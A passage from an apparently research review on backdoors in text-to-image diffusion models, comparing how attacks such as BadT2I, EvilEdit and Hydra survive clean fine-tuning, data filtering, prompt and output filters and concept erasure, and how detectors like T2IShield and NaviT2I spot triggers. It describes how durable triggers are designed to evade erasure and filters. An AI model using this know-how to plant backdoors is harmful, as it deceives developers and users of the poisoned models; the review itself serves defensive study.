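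The result shows that a trigger doesn't need rare tokens to survive. It is weaker evidence about common words in general, because Pokémon captions are unlikely to describe a cat chasing a butterfly across a yard. The trained projections process each prompt's vectors, and a word's vectors depend on the rest of the sentence, so a caption containing "cat" may still overlap little with the trigger.

Photographs of cats in gardens would be a harder test. Chen and colleagues found that incomplete versions of the scene sometimes set off the backdoor by mistake. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, this happened with 17.8% of prompts that left out the setting, such as "A cat suddenly chased the small butterfly", and with 14.5% of those that left out the action. It never happened with unrelated prompts. A clean picture captioned with an incomplete version of the scene would resemble the trigger and expose an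 error. If the gradient explanation is right, such pictures should weaken SemBD much faster than the Pokémon pictures did.

The attacker can reduce this weakness in advance with SemBD's penalty on fragments of the scene. Incomplete prompts set off the backdoor 77.8% of the time without the penalty and 3.0% of the time with the team's chosen setting. This average comes from a different mix of prompts than the rates above. By preventing accidental activations, the penalty also removes many of the errors that a user's own data might have corrected.

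### Training the text encoder instead

A comparison by Zhang and colleagues is harder to reconcile with BadT2I's survival. They fine-tuned only the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 models with five kinds of backdoor, using captioned photographs from MS-COCO. Each step used 16 examples, so 500 steps covered about 8,000. The table shows the attack success rates, including IBA, the team's own attack, which uses sentence structure as its trigger.

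| Attack | Where the backdoor sits | Before | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling the Artist | text encoder | 97.25% | 96.25% | 94.5% | 93.75% |
| IBA | text encoder | 97.5% | 96.25% | 89.5% | 85.5% |
| VillanDiffusion | LoRA adapter | 99.5% | 98.5% | 96% | 71.25% |
| EvilEdit | cross-attention projections | 75.75% | 65.75% | 34.75% | 12.25% |
| BadT2I | denoising network | 65.5% | 64% | 12% | 12% |

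The two backdoors in the text encoder survived best, even though that was the part the team trained. Rickrolling the Artist, which uses characters that hardly occur in photo captions, lost only 3.5 points, while IBA lost 12. IBA's trigger is a rare sentence structure made of ordinary words, so clean captions probably overlap with it more than with Rickrolling's characters. IBA should lose more if the gradient explanation is right, but the two attacks also differ in other ways.

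Fine-tuning the encoder nearly eliminated the BadT2I and EvilEdit backdoors, although it didn't change the weights that hold them. A backdoor in the denoising network is a learned response to particular vectors from the encoder. When training changes the encoder's shared layers, the trigger's vectors change too, and the network may no longer respond to them. The loss keeps the whole system accurate on ordinary prompts, but it includes no triggered prompts, so it doesn't keep the trigger's vectors matched to the network. Accidental damage, which the two-weight model leaves out, may therefore account for most of the removal.

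This could also explain why BadT2I survived 10,000 steps in one study and failed within 100 in the other. Zhai and colleagues planted their backdoor in the denoising network, so they probably fine-tuned only that network and left the trigger's vectors unchanged. The two studies may also have used different targets. Zhai and colleagues tested a patch, but the later study's starting rate of 65.5% is closer to their rates for objects and styles, which further training may remove more easily.

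The comparison suggests that replacing or retraining the text encoder could defend against backdoors in the denoising network with little compute. This wouldn't help much against attacks on the encoder itself unless the defender replaced it with a clean one. The evidence is also thin, because the comparison covers success and detection rates but not whether the fine-tuned models still produced good images. Encoder changes large enough to disable BadT2I could also have made the models fail on some legitimate prompts that MS-COCO doesn't cover.

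### Hydra: a backdoor that weakens slowly

The experiments so far test one round of clean fine-tuning. On sharing sites, a model may pass through many hands, and more than one person may add a backdoor to it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Awakening the Hydra*, designed an attack to last under those conditions. (They are a different team from the one that developed EvilEdit.)

Adding many backdoors to one model can cause what earlier researchers call implosion. The new ties require conflicting changes to the same weights, the triggers interfere with one another, and ordinary pictures get worse. Hydra tries to avoid this by keeping each tie narrow. Each trigger should work only alongside its assigned word, for example turning sunglasses into a sandwich, and should not affect the images from other prompts.

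The attacker first uses a search program to choose the triggers. It scores rare words by how far they move the assigned word's vector toward the target's. It penalises words that move the vector too far from its original meaning, make different triggered prompts too similar, or affect prompts assigned to other triggers. The program keeps the best candidates, recombines and alters some to make new ones, and repeats the process.

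The attacker then trains the text encoder with a temporary classifier that distinguishes ordinary prompts from each triggered concept. This pushes the encoder's vectors for the triggered concepts apart. Another loss term ties each triggered prompt to pictures of its target. Finally, the attacker trains the encoder and the denoising network jointly, using the ordinary loss. The data for this stage include clean pairs, poisoned pairs, and ordinary pairs with a trigger in the caption but an unchanged picture.

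These last pairs resemble the examples that quickly removed BadT2I's patch. In Hydra, they train the model to ignore the trigger unless the assigned word is also present. If a defender discovered the trigger and added it to random clean captions, the model might therefore already handle most of them correctly. The captions would also have to contain the assigned word to produce errors that further training could correct. This follows from the gradient explanation, but Wang and colleagues didn't test it.

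To simulate repeated reuse, the team had eight attackers modify a Stable Diffusion 1.5 model in turn, each with its own set of words, triggers and targets. People judged that 98.8% of the triggered pictures showed the target when the model had 50 ties between triggers and targets, and 97.5% when it had 500. FID on ordinary prompts rose from 18.7 for the clean model to 18.9 with 50 ties and 20.1 with 500.

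EvilEdit fared much worse under the same conditions. Its success rate fell from 78.3% with 50 ties to 25.8% with 500, and the share of ordinary pictures that matched their prompts fell from 60.1% to 22.4%. All of its edits change the same projections, so small overlaps could build up. However, this study's baseline results may be unreliable. VillanDiffusion had a success rate of zero according to the human judges, compared with 99.5% before fine-tuning in the study by Zhang and colleagues. EvilEdit's figures are also identical for three different datasets, which is unlikely if the team tested each dataset separately.

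In another experiment, the team planted Hydra first and then applied five other attacks to the same model. Hydra's success rate fell from 98.8% to 89.2%. With only two later attacks, it was 93.4%. The later attacks are a kind of further training, though on much stranger data than a normal user would have. They weakened the backdoor but were far from removing it.

Hydra's success rate also declined steadily as clean fine-tuning continued, while the model's accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed fairly stable. The decline was faster with full fine-tuning than with LoRA, possibly because LoRA restricts how the weights can change, which leaves fewer ways to disturb the trigger by accident.

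Even if a LoRA adapter suppressed a backdoor completely, anyone who used the model without the adapter would still have the full backdoor.

Wang and colleagues argue that Hydra lasts because it stores each tie in both the encoder and the denoising network. Their experiments don't isolate this cause. Removing parts of the method lowered success rates, but they measured those rates before any clean fine-tuning. Storing the tie twice should help if each part of the model can produce the target alone. But if the two parts have to work together, damage to either one could break the tie, as apparently happened with BadT2I.

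### When clean fine-tuning does help

Training on clean data can remove a backdoor from an image classifier if the training is strong enough. In *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning*, Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2023) tested this on classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, in which a visual trigger made the model choose the wrong label. Before fine-tuning, the backdoors worked 100% of the time. The team then trained the models for 100 passes over a clean set about 1% the size of the original training data, with a learning rate of 0.01. The table gives the range of results for four attacks.

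| Part trained and method | Backdoor success afterwards | Loss of ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| whole network, ordinary gradient descent | 3.8–4.9% | 3.9–7.4 points |
| last layer, ordinary gradient descent | 93.6–98.3% | 0.6–2.8 points |
| last layer, natural gradient | 0.4–2.6% | 1.6–5.4 points |

Training the whole network on data with no triggers removed the backdoors. For these classifiers, then, the simplest version of the gradient explanation, in which clean data can't affect the backdoor at all, is wrong. A visual trigger passes through the same filters as the rest of the picture, so clean pictures may overlap with it much more than ordinary captions overlap with a rare string. The learning rate was also a thousand times that in the embedding example, although rates for different optimisers aren't directly comparable.

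Karim and colleagues offer a different explanation. They suggest that a model that has learned both normal behaviour and a backdoor ends up in a sharp minimum of the loss, where small changes to the weights can steeply raise the loss on clean data, and that effective fine-tuning moves it to a flatter minimum. In one case, their main measure of sharpness fell from 574 to 4.4 when they trained the whole network, and the backdoor disappeared. When they trained just the last layer with ordinary gradient descent, sharpness fell only to 556 and the backdoor survived. These measurements show a correlation between flatness and removal, but don't establish that either caused the other.

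Their preferred method, natural gradient descent, also fits partial overlap. It rescales each step according to how strongly the model's predictions respond to changes in the weights, so directions that barely affect predictions on clean data get larger steps than they would under ordinary gradient descent. In the two-weight model, suppose half the clean prompts use only $w_1$ and the other half also use $w_2$ at a tenth of its strength. Ordinary gradient descent reduces $w_2$ very slowly, but a single full natural-gradient step sets it to zero. With no overlap, neither method would change $w_2$.

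By the same reasoning, clean fine-tuning of an image generator should work best when the new captions resemble the trigger and the model makes visible errors on them. A backdoor that also damages the images produced for ordinary words should therefore be easier to remove. For example, the DreamBooth attack that tied "[V] car" to a dog also spoiled most of the model's ordinary cars. Training on pictures of real cars would correct many of these errors and might also weaken the backdoor.

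Longer training can also weaken the trigger. VillanDiffusion still worked 96% of the time after 100 steps but only 71.25% after 500, so a test that stopped at 100 would have made it look almost impossible to remove. Claims of robustness are therefore hard to compare, because "survived fine-tuning" can describe anything from a few hundred steps to 10,000.

Longer or stronger training can also erase things the user wants to keep. From the model's weights alone, a hidden trigger looks much like any other rare string that strongly affects the picture, such as an obscure painter's name. If the new data mention neither, nothing in them would make training remove the trigger but keep the name. Mixing in pictures that the original model generated from ordinary prompts, as DreamBooth does to counter language drift, would help preserve a backdoored model's normal behaviour but wouldn't correct its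 response to the trigger.

Hydra's stable accuracy during fine-tuning suggests that fine-tuning doesn't always do much damage to a model's output. But that accuracy only measures whether a picture matches its prompt, so it can stay stable even if the model loses detail, variety or rarely requested subjects.

Chen and colleagues also tested SemBD against pruning, a blunter method that sets a chosen share of the model's weights to zero. Pruning 30% left the backdoor working 97% of the time, and pruning 40% reduced this to 63%. At 50%, the backdoor stopped working, but FID doubled from 23.8 to 47.5. The CLIP score on ordinary prompts also fell from 25.3 to 17.4, which means the model followed prompts much less closely.

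In all these tests, the attackers controlled the image generator's training, and they often added extra losses to keep its ordinary behaviour intact. A backdoor planted only through poisoned web data might be less cleanly separated from ordinary prompts, so clean fine-tuning might remove more of it. But it could also persist as the others did, because a user's new captions would still be unlikely to contain a rare trigger.

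## Can filters or concept erasure stop the forbidden output?

A company that runs an image generator can try to stop forbidden pictures by filtering the training data, users' prompts and the model's output. It can also use concept erasure, which changes the model's weights so that the model no longer generates a specified person, object or kind of content. Most of these measures require the company to know what to look for, but only the attacker knows a backdoor's trigger.

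### Filtering the training pairs

The most common filter for web-scraped image-caption pairs discards a pair if its CLIP score, which measures how well the caption fits the picture, is too low. For LAION-5B, a public collection of 5.85 billion pairs, English captions had to score above 0.28. According to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025), this filtering removed about 90% of the crawled data.

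Such a filter should catch crude poisoning, where the caption is a poor match for the picture. Examples are a picture of a cat with a caption about a dog, or a caption that reads "a photo of" followed by a random string, which matches almost no picture well. An attacker could instead describe the picture accurately and add the trigger at the end. CLIP scores the caption as a whole, so a few odd tokens might lower the score only slightly. But the model would learn little about the trigger from this caption, because the trigger has to predict something about the picture that the other words don't already describe.

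Clean-label poisoning gets past filters that check whether captions match their images because its captions are accurate, as in the example of the bald president in a red tie. The poisoned pairs that Naseh and colleagues trained on had all passed a similarity threshold of 0.3, and a stricter threshold would not separate them from clean pairs.

An image and its caption can match well and still be harmful. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), an audit of CLIP filtering, cites earlier work with hypothetical racist and misogynist captions that would pass the filter while reasonable captions would fail. *LAION-5B* (2022) used CLIP vectors to filter out illegal images, but only tagged potentially offensive ones and let users decide whether to exclude them. The paper warned that automated filters would probably miss some harmful images and remove harmless ones.

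### What an audit of LAION-5B found

Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, searched LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). He relied mainly on hashes, short fingerprints computed from image files. A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single byte changes, while a perceptual hash stays similar when someone resizes or recompresses the picture. The investigators compared the hashes with databases of known abuse images, so they didn't have to look at the pictures. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed matches where it could, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

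The audit identified 1,008 links, or 0.000017% of the total, according to LAION (2024), the non-profit organisation that compiled the collection. LAION withdrew the collection in December 2023. By then the collection had been public for more than a year, and the developers of Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen had all disclosed training on parts of it, as *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) notes.

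LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. It removed 2,236 links, including the original 1,008, after comparing the collection with 16.2 million hashes from two child-protection organisations and further hashes from Thiel. LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead. Hash matching is a reasonable way to find material already on the lists, but it can't find an image that nobody has reported. Thiel's nearest-neighbour searches and classifiers had also found new candidates, which outside parties later verified.

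To catch unlisted material, LAION combined a keyword search of the captions with a classifier that scores how likely a picture is to be unsafe. It removed about 65 million pairs with suspicious captions and scores above 0.95. A stricter version of the collection uses a cutoff of 0.45 and omits about 176 million pairs. LAION chose 0.95 because nearly all the known matches scored above 0.99, although according to its log, Thiel supplied hashes for 92 samples that scored below 0.95. LAION concluded that current filters alone are not reliable enough to keep this material out of web-scale data.

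The audit shows that about a thousand unwanted images, as many as some poisoning attacks use, can remain in a huge collection even when its makers are trying to remove such images. It did not test poisoning, since nobody is known to have placed these images there to influence a model. Poisoned pairs would be harder to find, because a picture of a cat or a man in a red tie is not on any organisation's list, and a classifier for unsafe images is not designed to flag it.

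Hashes help against an attacker who buys an expired domain and replaces the pictures there. LAION computed hashes for the original images in early 2023, following research by Carlini and colleagues on that attack. Anyone who downloads the pictures now can compare each file's hash with the recorded one and reject a replacement. This check doesn't catch pictures that were already poisoned when LAION computed their hashes, and it rejects harmless pictures that a website has since resized or recompressed.

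Outsiders can do little to check how the training data of newer models was filtered. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) found that developers have become cautious about disclosing their training data. The public description of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (2024), for example, mentions only "synthetic data and filtered publicly available data". Cleaning a dataset also doesn't change the copies and models people have already made from it.

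### Filtering prompts

A prompt filter can reject a request for a named politician or for nudity, either by searching for banned words or by using another model to assess the request's meaning. A banned-word list can't include a string that the defender doesn't know. A model that assesses meaning would detect that a random string is odd, but not that it stands for a particular person.

A service could reject every prompt with unfamiliar strings, but this would also block prompts containing product names, foreign words or typing errors, and it still would not be enough. *Erased but Not Forgotten* (Braun, Grebe and colleagues, 2026) compared five triggers that each produced a celebrity's face, averaging their success rates over four ways of planting the backdoor.

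| Trigger | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| "Alex Morgan Reed", a made-up name | 86.5% |
| an emoji | 85.7% |
| "rhWPpSuE", a random string | 85.3% |
| "42" | 83.3% |
| a zero-width space | 60.5% |

A filter could easily strip out the zero-width space, but this was also the weakest trigger. The team attributes this to the model treating the character much like an empty string. No service could reject every prompt that contains a number or an unfamiliar name.

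Not every string works, even though the other four had similar scores. When Braun and colleagues tied five random strings to five celebrities in one model, three worked well, one worked 14.4% of the time, and one never worked.

A blocklist is useful once somebody has discovered the trigger. Blocking the string is quick and doesn't require changing the model. But an attacker can plant several triggers for the same target, so blocking one may leave others active.

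### Checking the finished picture

An output classifier examines the generated picture and blocks anything that appears to belong to a forbidden category. It works the same way whether the prompt contained a celebrity's name or a random string, which makes it the most useful filter against a backdoor with a recognisably forbidden target. Braun and colleagues counted an attack on a celebrity's identity as successful only when a classifier recognised the person. A service that ran the same classifier on its output could therefore have blocked every success they counted.

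Such a classifier would still miss some forbidden pictures and wrongly block some harmless ones. Suppose a service produces a million pictures a day, of which 100 are forbidden. A classifier that catches 95% of the forbidden pictures and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would block 95 forbidden pictures and about 10,000 harmless ones. A higher threshold would block fewer harmless pictures but miss more forbidden ones. Borderline cases, such as a nude in a painting or a medical illustration, make the threshold harder to choose. LAION faced the same choice when filtering its training data, where lowering the cutoff from 0.95 to 0.45 nearly tripled the number of pairs it removed.

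A classifier also covers only the categories that its operator has listed, so it would pass a backpack with a company's logo, or a cat when the user asked for a dog. A second check that compares the picture with the prompt would probably catch the cat. It would do little against the biases that Naseh and colleagues planted, such as a bald president in a red tie, because the prompt doesn't mention the president's hair or tie. When a prompt contained both "president" and "writing", the CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, was 19.7 for the poisoned model and 19.8 for a clean one.

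*Towards Human-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* claims that its clean-label attack evades commercial content filters. This could mean that a classifier failed to detect a forbidden picture, or that the picture contained nothing the classifier was meant to block, in which case the classifier did not fail.

An output classifier is a separate program that checks pictures after the generator has made them, so anyone who runs an open model can leave it out. Developers of open models therefore have a reason to change the generator's weights rather than rely on a classifier.

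### Cutting the path from a name to a picture

Most concept erasure methods start with the concept's name and change how the model responds to it. ESD, one of the earlier methods, trains the network to move away from the concept when it sees the name. In the description by Braun and colleagues, the network learns to predict

$$y=\epsilon_{\text{old}}(z_t,t,\varnothing)-\mu\,\big[\epsilon_{\text{old}}(z_t,t,c_e)-\epsilon_{\text{old}}(z_t,t,\varnothing)\big]$$

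when it receives the name $c_e$. Here $\epsilon_{\text{old}}$ is the prediction of a frozen copy of the original model, $\varnothing$ is an empty prompt and $\mu$ sets the strength. The bracket is the difference that the name makes to the prediction. Classifier-free guidance adds this difference to bring out the prompt, while ESD subtracts it. If one number in the prediction is 2 without the name and 5 with it, then with $\mu=1$ the new goal is $2-(5-2)=-1$.

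UCE changes only the cross-attention projections and, like EvilEdit, needs no training. It replaces each projection $W$ with a matrix $W^*$ that minimises

$$\|W^*c_e-Wc_a\|^2+\sum_r\|W^*c_r-Wc_r\|^2$$

The first term makes the model treat the name $c_e$ as it used to treat a harmless replacement $c_a$, such as "a person". The second term preserves its response to a set of other concepts $c_r$.

The formula helps explain how another path to the forbidden output can survive. If EvilEdit's penalty on the size of the change replaced the second term, the edit would shift any other vector's key or value in proportion to that vector's dot product with $c_e$, the name's vector, as EvilEdit's own change does. The edit would therefore barely affect a trigger whose vector has a dot product near zero with $c_e$. Similarly, ESD trains on the name, so the trigger may never produce an error for training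 to correct. Clean fine-tuning leaves triggers in place for much the same reason.

Some methods look for other paths before erasing them. RECE begins with UCE, then searches for a vector $c$ that still gives the old keys and values:

$$\min_c\;\|W^*c-Wc_e\|^2+\lambda\|c\|^2$$

It erases the vector it finds and repeats the search. RECELER also searches for inputs that bring the concept back, but adds small modules to the denoising network to suppress the concept. AdvUnlearn trains the text encoder against such inputs. MACE, which doesn't search for them, removes traces of the concept from the words around its name, then trains LoRA adapters to suppress the concept in the regions of the picture where it appears.

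All of these methods require the defender to specify a concept to erase. Naseh and colleagues point out that a defender usually doesn't know which bias an attacker has planted, and so wouldn't think to erase, for example, bald presidents.

### How much of the concept remains

An erased model can lose the link between a name and its picture but still be able to draw the picture. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish between steering a model away from a concept and making it less likely to draw the concept at all. To tell these apart, they erased ten objects and three art styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tried several ways of bringing them back.

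One test used Textual Inversion to learn a new vector that would make the erased model draw the concept. In another, the original model ran the first 10 of 50 denoising steps, and the erased model ran the rest. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the concept. The last column gives the accuracy for unrelated concepts with ordinary prompts.

| Erasure method | Plain name | Learned vector | After 10 steps by the original model | Unrelated concepts |
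|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD, cross-attention only | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| ESD, other layers | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

All seven erasure methods seem to work when the prompt uses only the concept's plain name, but after UCE, a new vector learned by Textual Inversion brought the concept back in 71.2% of pictures. Textual Inversion doesn't change the network's weights, so the network must still have been able to draw the concept. If the vector could supply the whole picture by itself, it should also have worked after gradient ascent, which trains the model to do worse on pictures of the concept, but it succeeded only 0.6% of the time in that case.

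Methods that removed more of the concept also did more damage to unrelated concepts. The three that best resisted the learned vector had the lowest scores on those concepts. STEREO, which alternates between searching for inputs that bring the concept back and erasing what it finds, resisted the learned vector well. It did worse when the original model had started the picture, so resistance to one kind of input doesn't guarantee resistance to another. The 10-step test somewhat favors the attacker, though, because the unfinished picture may already contain an outline of the concept.

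Lu and colleagues found these paths after erasure. An attacker with a backdoor can prepare one beforehand.

### A trigger planted before erasure

Braun and colleagues tested concept erasure on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They tied the random string "rhWPpSuE" to one of ten celebrities, then erased the celebrity by name, as a defender who didn't know the string would. Their strongest attack, called deep, changes weights throughout the denoising network. A second attack uses only poisoned pairs. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased celebrity, and how often it recognised other celebrities after erasure on a clean model.

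| Erasure method | Name, clean model | Trigger, deep attack | Trigger, poisoned pairs | Other celebrities, clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 92.0% | 91.8% | 85.7% | 91.6% |
| UCE | 0.4% | 82.5% | 37.8% | 91.4% |
| ESD | 3.9% | 55.0% | 20.8% | 83.9% |
| MACE | 1.9% | 49.2% | 43.7% | 91.3% |
| RECE | 0.1% | 79.7% | 80.2% | 70.9% |
| RECELER | 0.1% | 19.0% | 36.3% | 67.4% |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.0% | 57.1% | 0.3% | 91.7% |

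Although all six methods appeared to succeed when tested with only the celebrity's name, the trigger still produced the celebrity in 19% to 82% of pictures after the deep attack. RECELER resisted that attack best, but it reduced recognition of other celebrities from 91.6% to 67.4%, even when the model had no backdoor. RECE did nearly as much damage and stopped few of the triggered pictures.

AdvUnlearn had the best results against poisoned pairs. For celebrities, it almost completely removed that backdoor and, on a clean model, left other celebrities intact. It was less effective for objects such as birds and ships, where the trigger still produced the target 28.4% of the time, compared with the 10% expected by chance from a ten-class classifier. After the deep attack, the trigger worked on objects 71.6% of the time across all six methods, ranging from 34.9% to 94.4%.

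The results for poisoned pairs are also evidence that data alone can plant a trigger. They are much better evidence than attacks that add their own loss terms, because the team used the ordinary training loss. Before any erasure, the random string produced the intended celebrity 85.7% of the time. But the team trained a finished model for another 100,000 steps, one pair at a time, and about 1% of those pairs were poisoned. An outsider could hardly supply 1% of a web-scale collection, and a similarity filter might have discarded captions that contained only a short phrase and a random string. The attack also reduced recognition of other celebrities to 77.0%, which a careful developer might notice.

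### Why some paths survive and others don't

The team also used versions of two older attacks, and the results show that the backdoor's location matters. The Rickrolling attack alters the text encoder so that the denoising network receives nearly the same input for the trigger as for the celebrity's name. A method that changes the network's response to the name therefore also changes its response to the trigger. The trigger worked less than 10% of the time after each of the five methods that alter the denoising network, but 44% of the time after AdvUnlearn, which changes the encoder.

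The EvilEdit attack gives the trigger the name's old keys and values. UCE changes how the model handles the name's vector but not the trigger's, and the trigger still worked 68.9% of the time afterwards. RECE searches for vectors that still produce the old keys and values, and it reduced the success rate to almost zero. Its search probably fails against the deep attack because that trigger can produce the celebrity's face through changes in other layers. Braun and colleagues didn't trace the path directly, so this explanation is an inference from the success rates.

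The result also depends on when the defender stops. After 30 rounds of erasure with RECELER, the model no longer drew the celebrity when given the name, but the trigger still worked about half the time. Further rounds weakened the trigger but also lowered the recognition rate for other celebrities to below 80%. With RECE and MACE, some erased celebrities began to reappear as erasure continued.

The team's settings for these defences may affect the comparison. They cut RECELER from 1,000 rounds to 100 to protect images of other celebrities, and used a faster, approximate version of AdvUnlearn that took seven hours for 1,000 steps instead of 30. Longer or more exact erasure might remove more of the backdoor, though the RECELER results suggest it would also do more damage.

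An attacker can add spare triggers. When Braun and colleagues planted three random strings for the same celebrity, all three survived erasure to some extent. With MACE and RECE, however, the extra triggers also made the celebrity's name harder to erase, which could reveal that something was wrong.

It is harder to predict whether erasure will remove a particular trigger. In the experiment with five strings and five celebrities, MACE reduced the success rate of "rhWPpSuE" from 87.6% to 0.4%, but other triggers in the same model remained largely intact. The team has no explanation for the difference. An attacker couldn't rely on every trigger surviving, but the disappearance of one wouldn't prove to a defender that the others were gone.

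### Mixed results on explicit content

For explicit content, Braun and colleagues erased four words such as "nudity", then added the trigger to the start of 931 prompts from a public set of sexual requests. A classifier counted exposed body parts in the resulting pictures, so one picture could count more than once.

| Erasure method | Clean model | Poisoned pairs | Text encoder attack | Cross-attention attack | Deep attack |
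|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 83 | 262 | 137 | 484 | 897 |
| ESD | 197 | 126 | 218 | 765 | 820 |
| MACE | 45 | 54 | 107 | 43 | 315 |
| RECE | 52 | 333 | 92 | 52 | 819 |
| RECELER | 34 | 156 | 7 | 29 | 131 |
| AdvUnlearn | 18 | 2 | 63 | 38 | 38 |

The deep attack raised the number of detections for every erasure method, by about sevenfold on average. The largest increase was nearly sixteenfold, for RECE. AdvUnlearn had only 20 more detections across 931 prompts, too small an increase to call a serious failure of erasure.

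The other attacks sometimes reduced the number of detections instead. Poisoned pairs lowered it from 197 to 126 after ESD and from 18 to 2 after AdvUnlearn, and the text encoder attack lowered it for RECELER. Explicit content has many names and forms, so it may be harder to tie reliably to one string than a person's face is. Every prompt was already a sexual request, so the experiment measures how far the trigger undid the erasure, not what it would do to an innocent prompt.

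Newer models were vulnerable too, although the evidence is thinner. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, only UCE, ESD and RECE worked well enough to test. After the deep attack, the trigger still produced the celebrity 86.8% of the time with UCE, 71.3% with ESD and 91.2% with RECE. The team also tested FLUX, a generator with a different kind of denoising network, but only for explicit content and with attacks that change weights. Erasure was weaker on FLUX even without an attack, leaving 275 detections of explicit content after ESD and 245 after UCE. The deep attack raised these counts to 761 and 702.

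Erasure may reveal that a model has been poisoned. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, ESD normally reduced recognition of the named celebrity to 13.4%, but recognition was 56.0% after the text encoder attack. A developer who knows how well a method usually works could treat such a result as a warning. Comparing the model's weights with those of a clean copy can also reveal tampering. The cross-attention attack left the clearest traces, while the text encoder and deep attacks were harder to spot.

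Prompts with the trigger can also cause unusual activity inside the model. T2IShield, a detector that monitors the model while it processes a prompt, separated triggered prompts from clean ones with an AUC of about 90% for the deep attack on celebrities. In other words, a randomly chosen triggered prompt was scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one about 90% of the time. The detector would not necessarily catch 90% of triggers at an acceptable rate of false alarms.

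### Erasing more than the name

Later work on erasure targets more than one word or way of reaching a concept. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) replaces the single keyword with a range of descriptions. It reports that this erases celebrities more fully, improving a score assigned by a GPT model by roughly 50%, and makes concepts harder to recover. The wider range should help against synonyms and indirect requests, but a random string is unlikely to resemble any of the descriptions.

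Methods that search for leftover paths to the concept don't have to guess the words that lead to it. But Yin et al. (2025), in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, describe how repeatedly searching for vectors that bring the concept back takes significant computation. Braun and colleagues' results also show that such a search can miss a path that an attacker prepared in advance.

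Some ways of recovering an erased concept don't depend on the prompt's wording. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) tested erased models with learned vectors and with starting noise obtained by running the generator backwards from a real picture. Both methods brought back concepts that stayed hidden with plain prompts. The study proposes a module that suppresses the concept during generation, without retraining the model. Someone running an open model could leave this module out, just as they could an output classifier.

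*Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) found that a prompt that appears safe in one test may reproduce the erased concept when generation starts from different random noise. A defender therefore needs to generate several pictures for each prompt before deciding that erasure has worked, whether or not the model has a backdoor. The paper's method concentrates erasure on the starting noise most likely to bring the concept back.

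*VisualErase* (October 2026) comes closest to addressing the underlying problem. It argues that robust erasure has to remove the routes by which the model forms the forbidden picture, not just suppress particular words, and it redirects those routes during training. In principle, this could block a trigger that the defender doesn't know, because the trigger and the target's name have to lead to similar pictures. Braun and colleagues, who left methods that work on the picture for future research, caution that such methods can only suppress the routes their training covers, and a backdoor might use another one. A developer could test this by planting a known trigger in a copy of the model, erasing the target without using the trigger, and checking whether the trigger still works.

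## Can a defender recognise a prompt that contains a trigger?

Someone who runs a downloaded generator can inspect each prompt and refuse any that seem to contain a trigger. The defender knows neither the trigger nor its target, so they have to rely on traces that a triggered prompt leaves inside the model or in its images. These detectors don't change the weights, so they can't damage the generator, but they also leave the backdoor in place.

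### Signs that a trigger has taken over the picture

T2IShield monitors the cross-attention maps, which show the picture regions that draw on each token. For a prompt about a dog in a field, the map for "dog" is strongest where the dog appears, and the map for "field" covers the grass. Some triggers give all the tokens' maps nearly the same shape. The detector's simplest test therefore measures how much the maps differ. In simplified notation, the formula that Zhang and colleagues give for it is

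$$F=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\|M^i-\bar{M}\|$$

Here $L$ is the number of tokens, $M^i$ is the map for token $i$ and $\bar{M}$ is the average of all the maps. The double bars denote the distance between two maps. Suppose a picture has just two regions, and the maps for two tokens are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each is 0.71 from their average, so $F$ is 0.71. If a trigger changes the maps to (0.6, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.5), $F$ falls to 0.07, and the detector flags the prompt. A second version of the test uses the covariances of the maps to catch subtler changes. Both versions need access to the model's internals.

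UFID needs only the finished pictures, so it could also check a model behind a commercial service. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how UFID makes slightly altered versions of a prompt, generates a picture from each and measures how similar the pictures are. If changing the words hardly changes the picture, a trigger may be controlling the result. This takes a lot of computation because UFID needs four pictures for every prompt.

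T2IShield and UFID both work best when the trigger replaces the whole picture. Zhai, Li and colleagues, in *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation*, tested how far this holds by blanking out one word at a time and counting the model's strongly active neurons. In models attacked with Rickrolling or VillanDiffusion, removing an ordinary word from a triggered prompt barely changed the count. Removing one still had an effect with BadT2I and EvilEdit, which can change a patch or a single object. With those attacks, a triggered prompt can produce varied pictures with a normal division of attention, which gives both detectors little to find.

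### A word with an unusually large early effect

Zhai and two of his co-authors had helped to create BadT2I. Their team's detector, NaviT2I, looks for a single word with an outsized influence on the model. It blanks out each word in turn, skipping common ones such as "the", and runs only the first denoising step. For word $k$ it computes

$$V_k=\frac{\delta(c,c_k)}{D(c,c_k)}$$

where $c$ is the full prompt and $c_k$ is the prompt without the word. The numerator $\delta$ measures how much the neurons' activity changes, added up over the network's layers. The denominator $D$ measures how far the text encoder's vectors move. Dividing by it allows for the fact that removing an important word should have a larger effect than removing a minor one.

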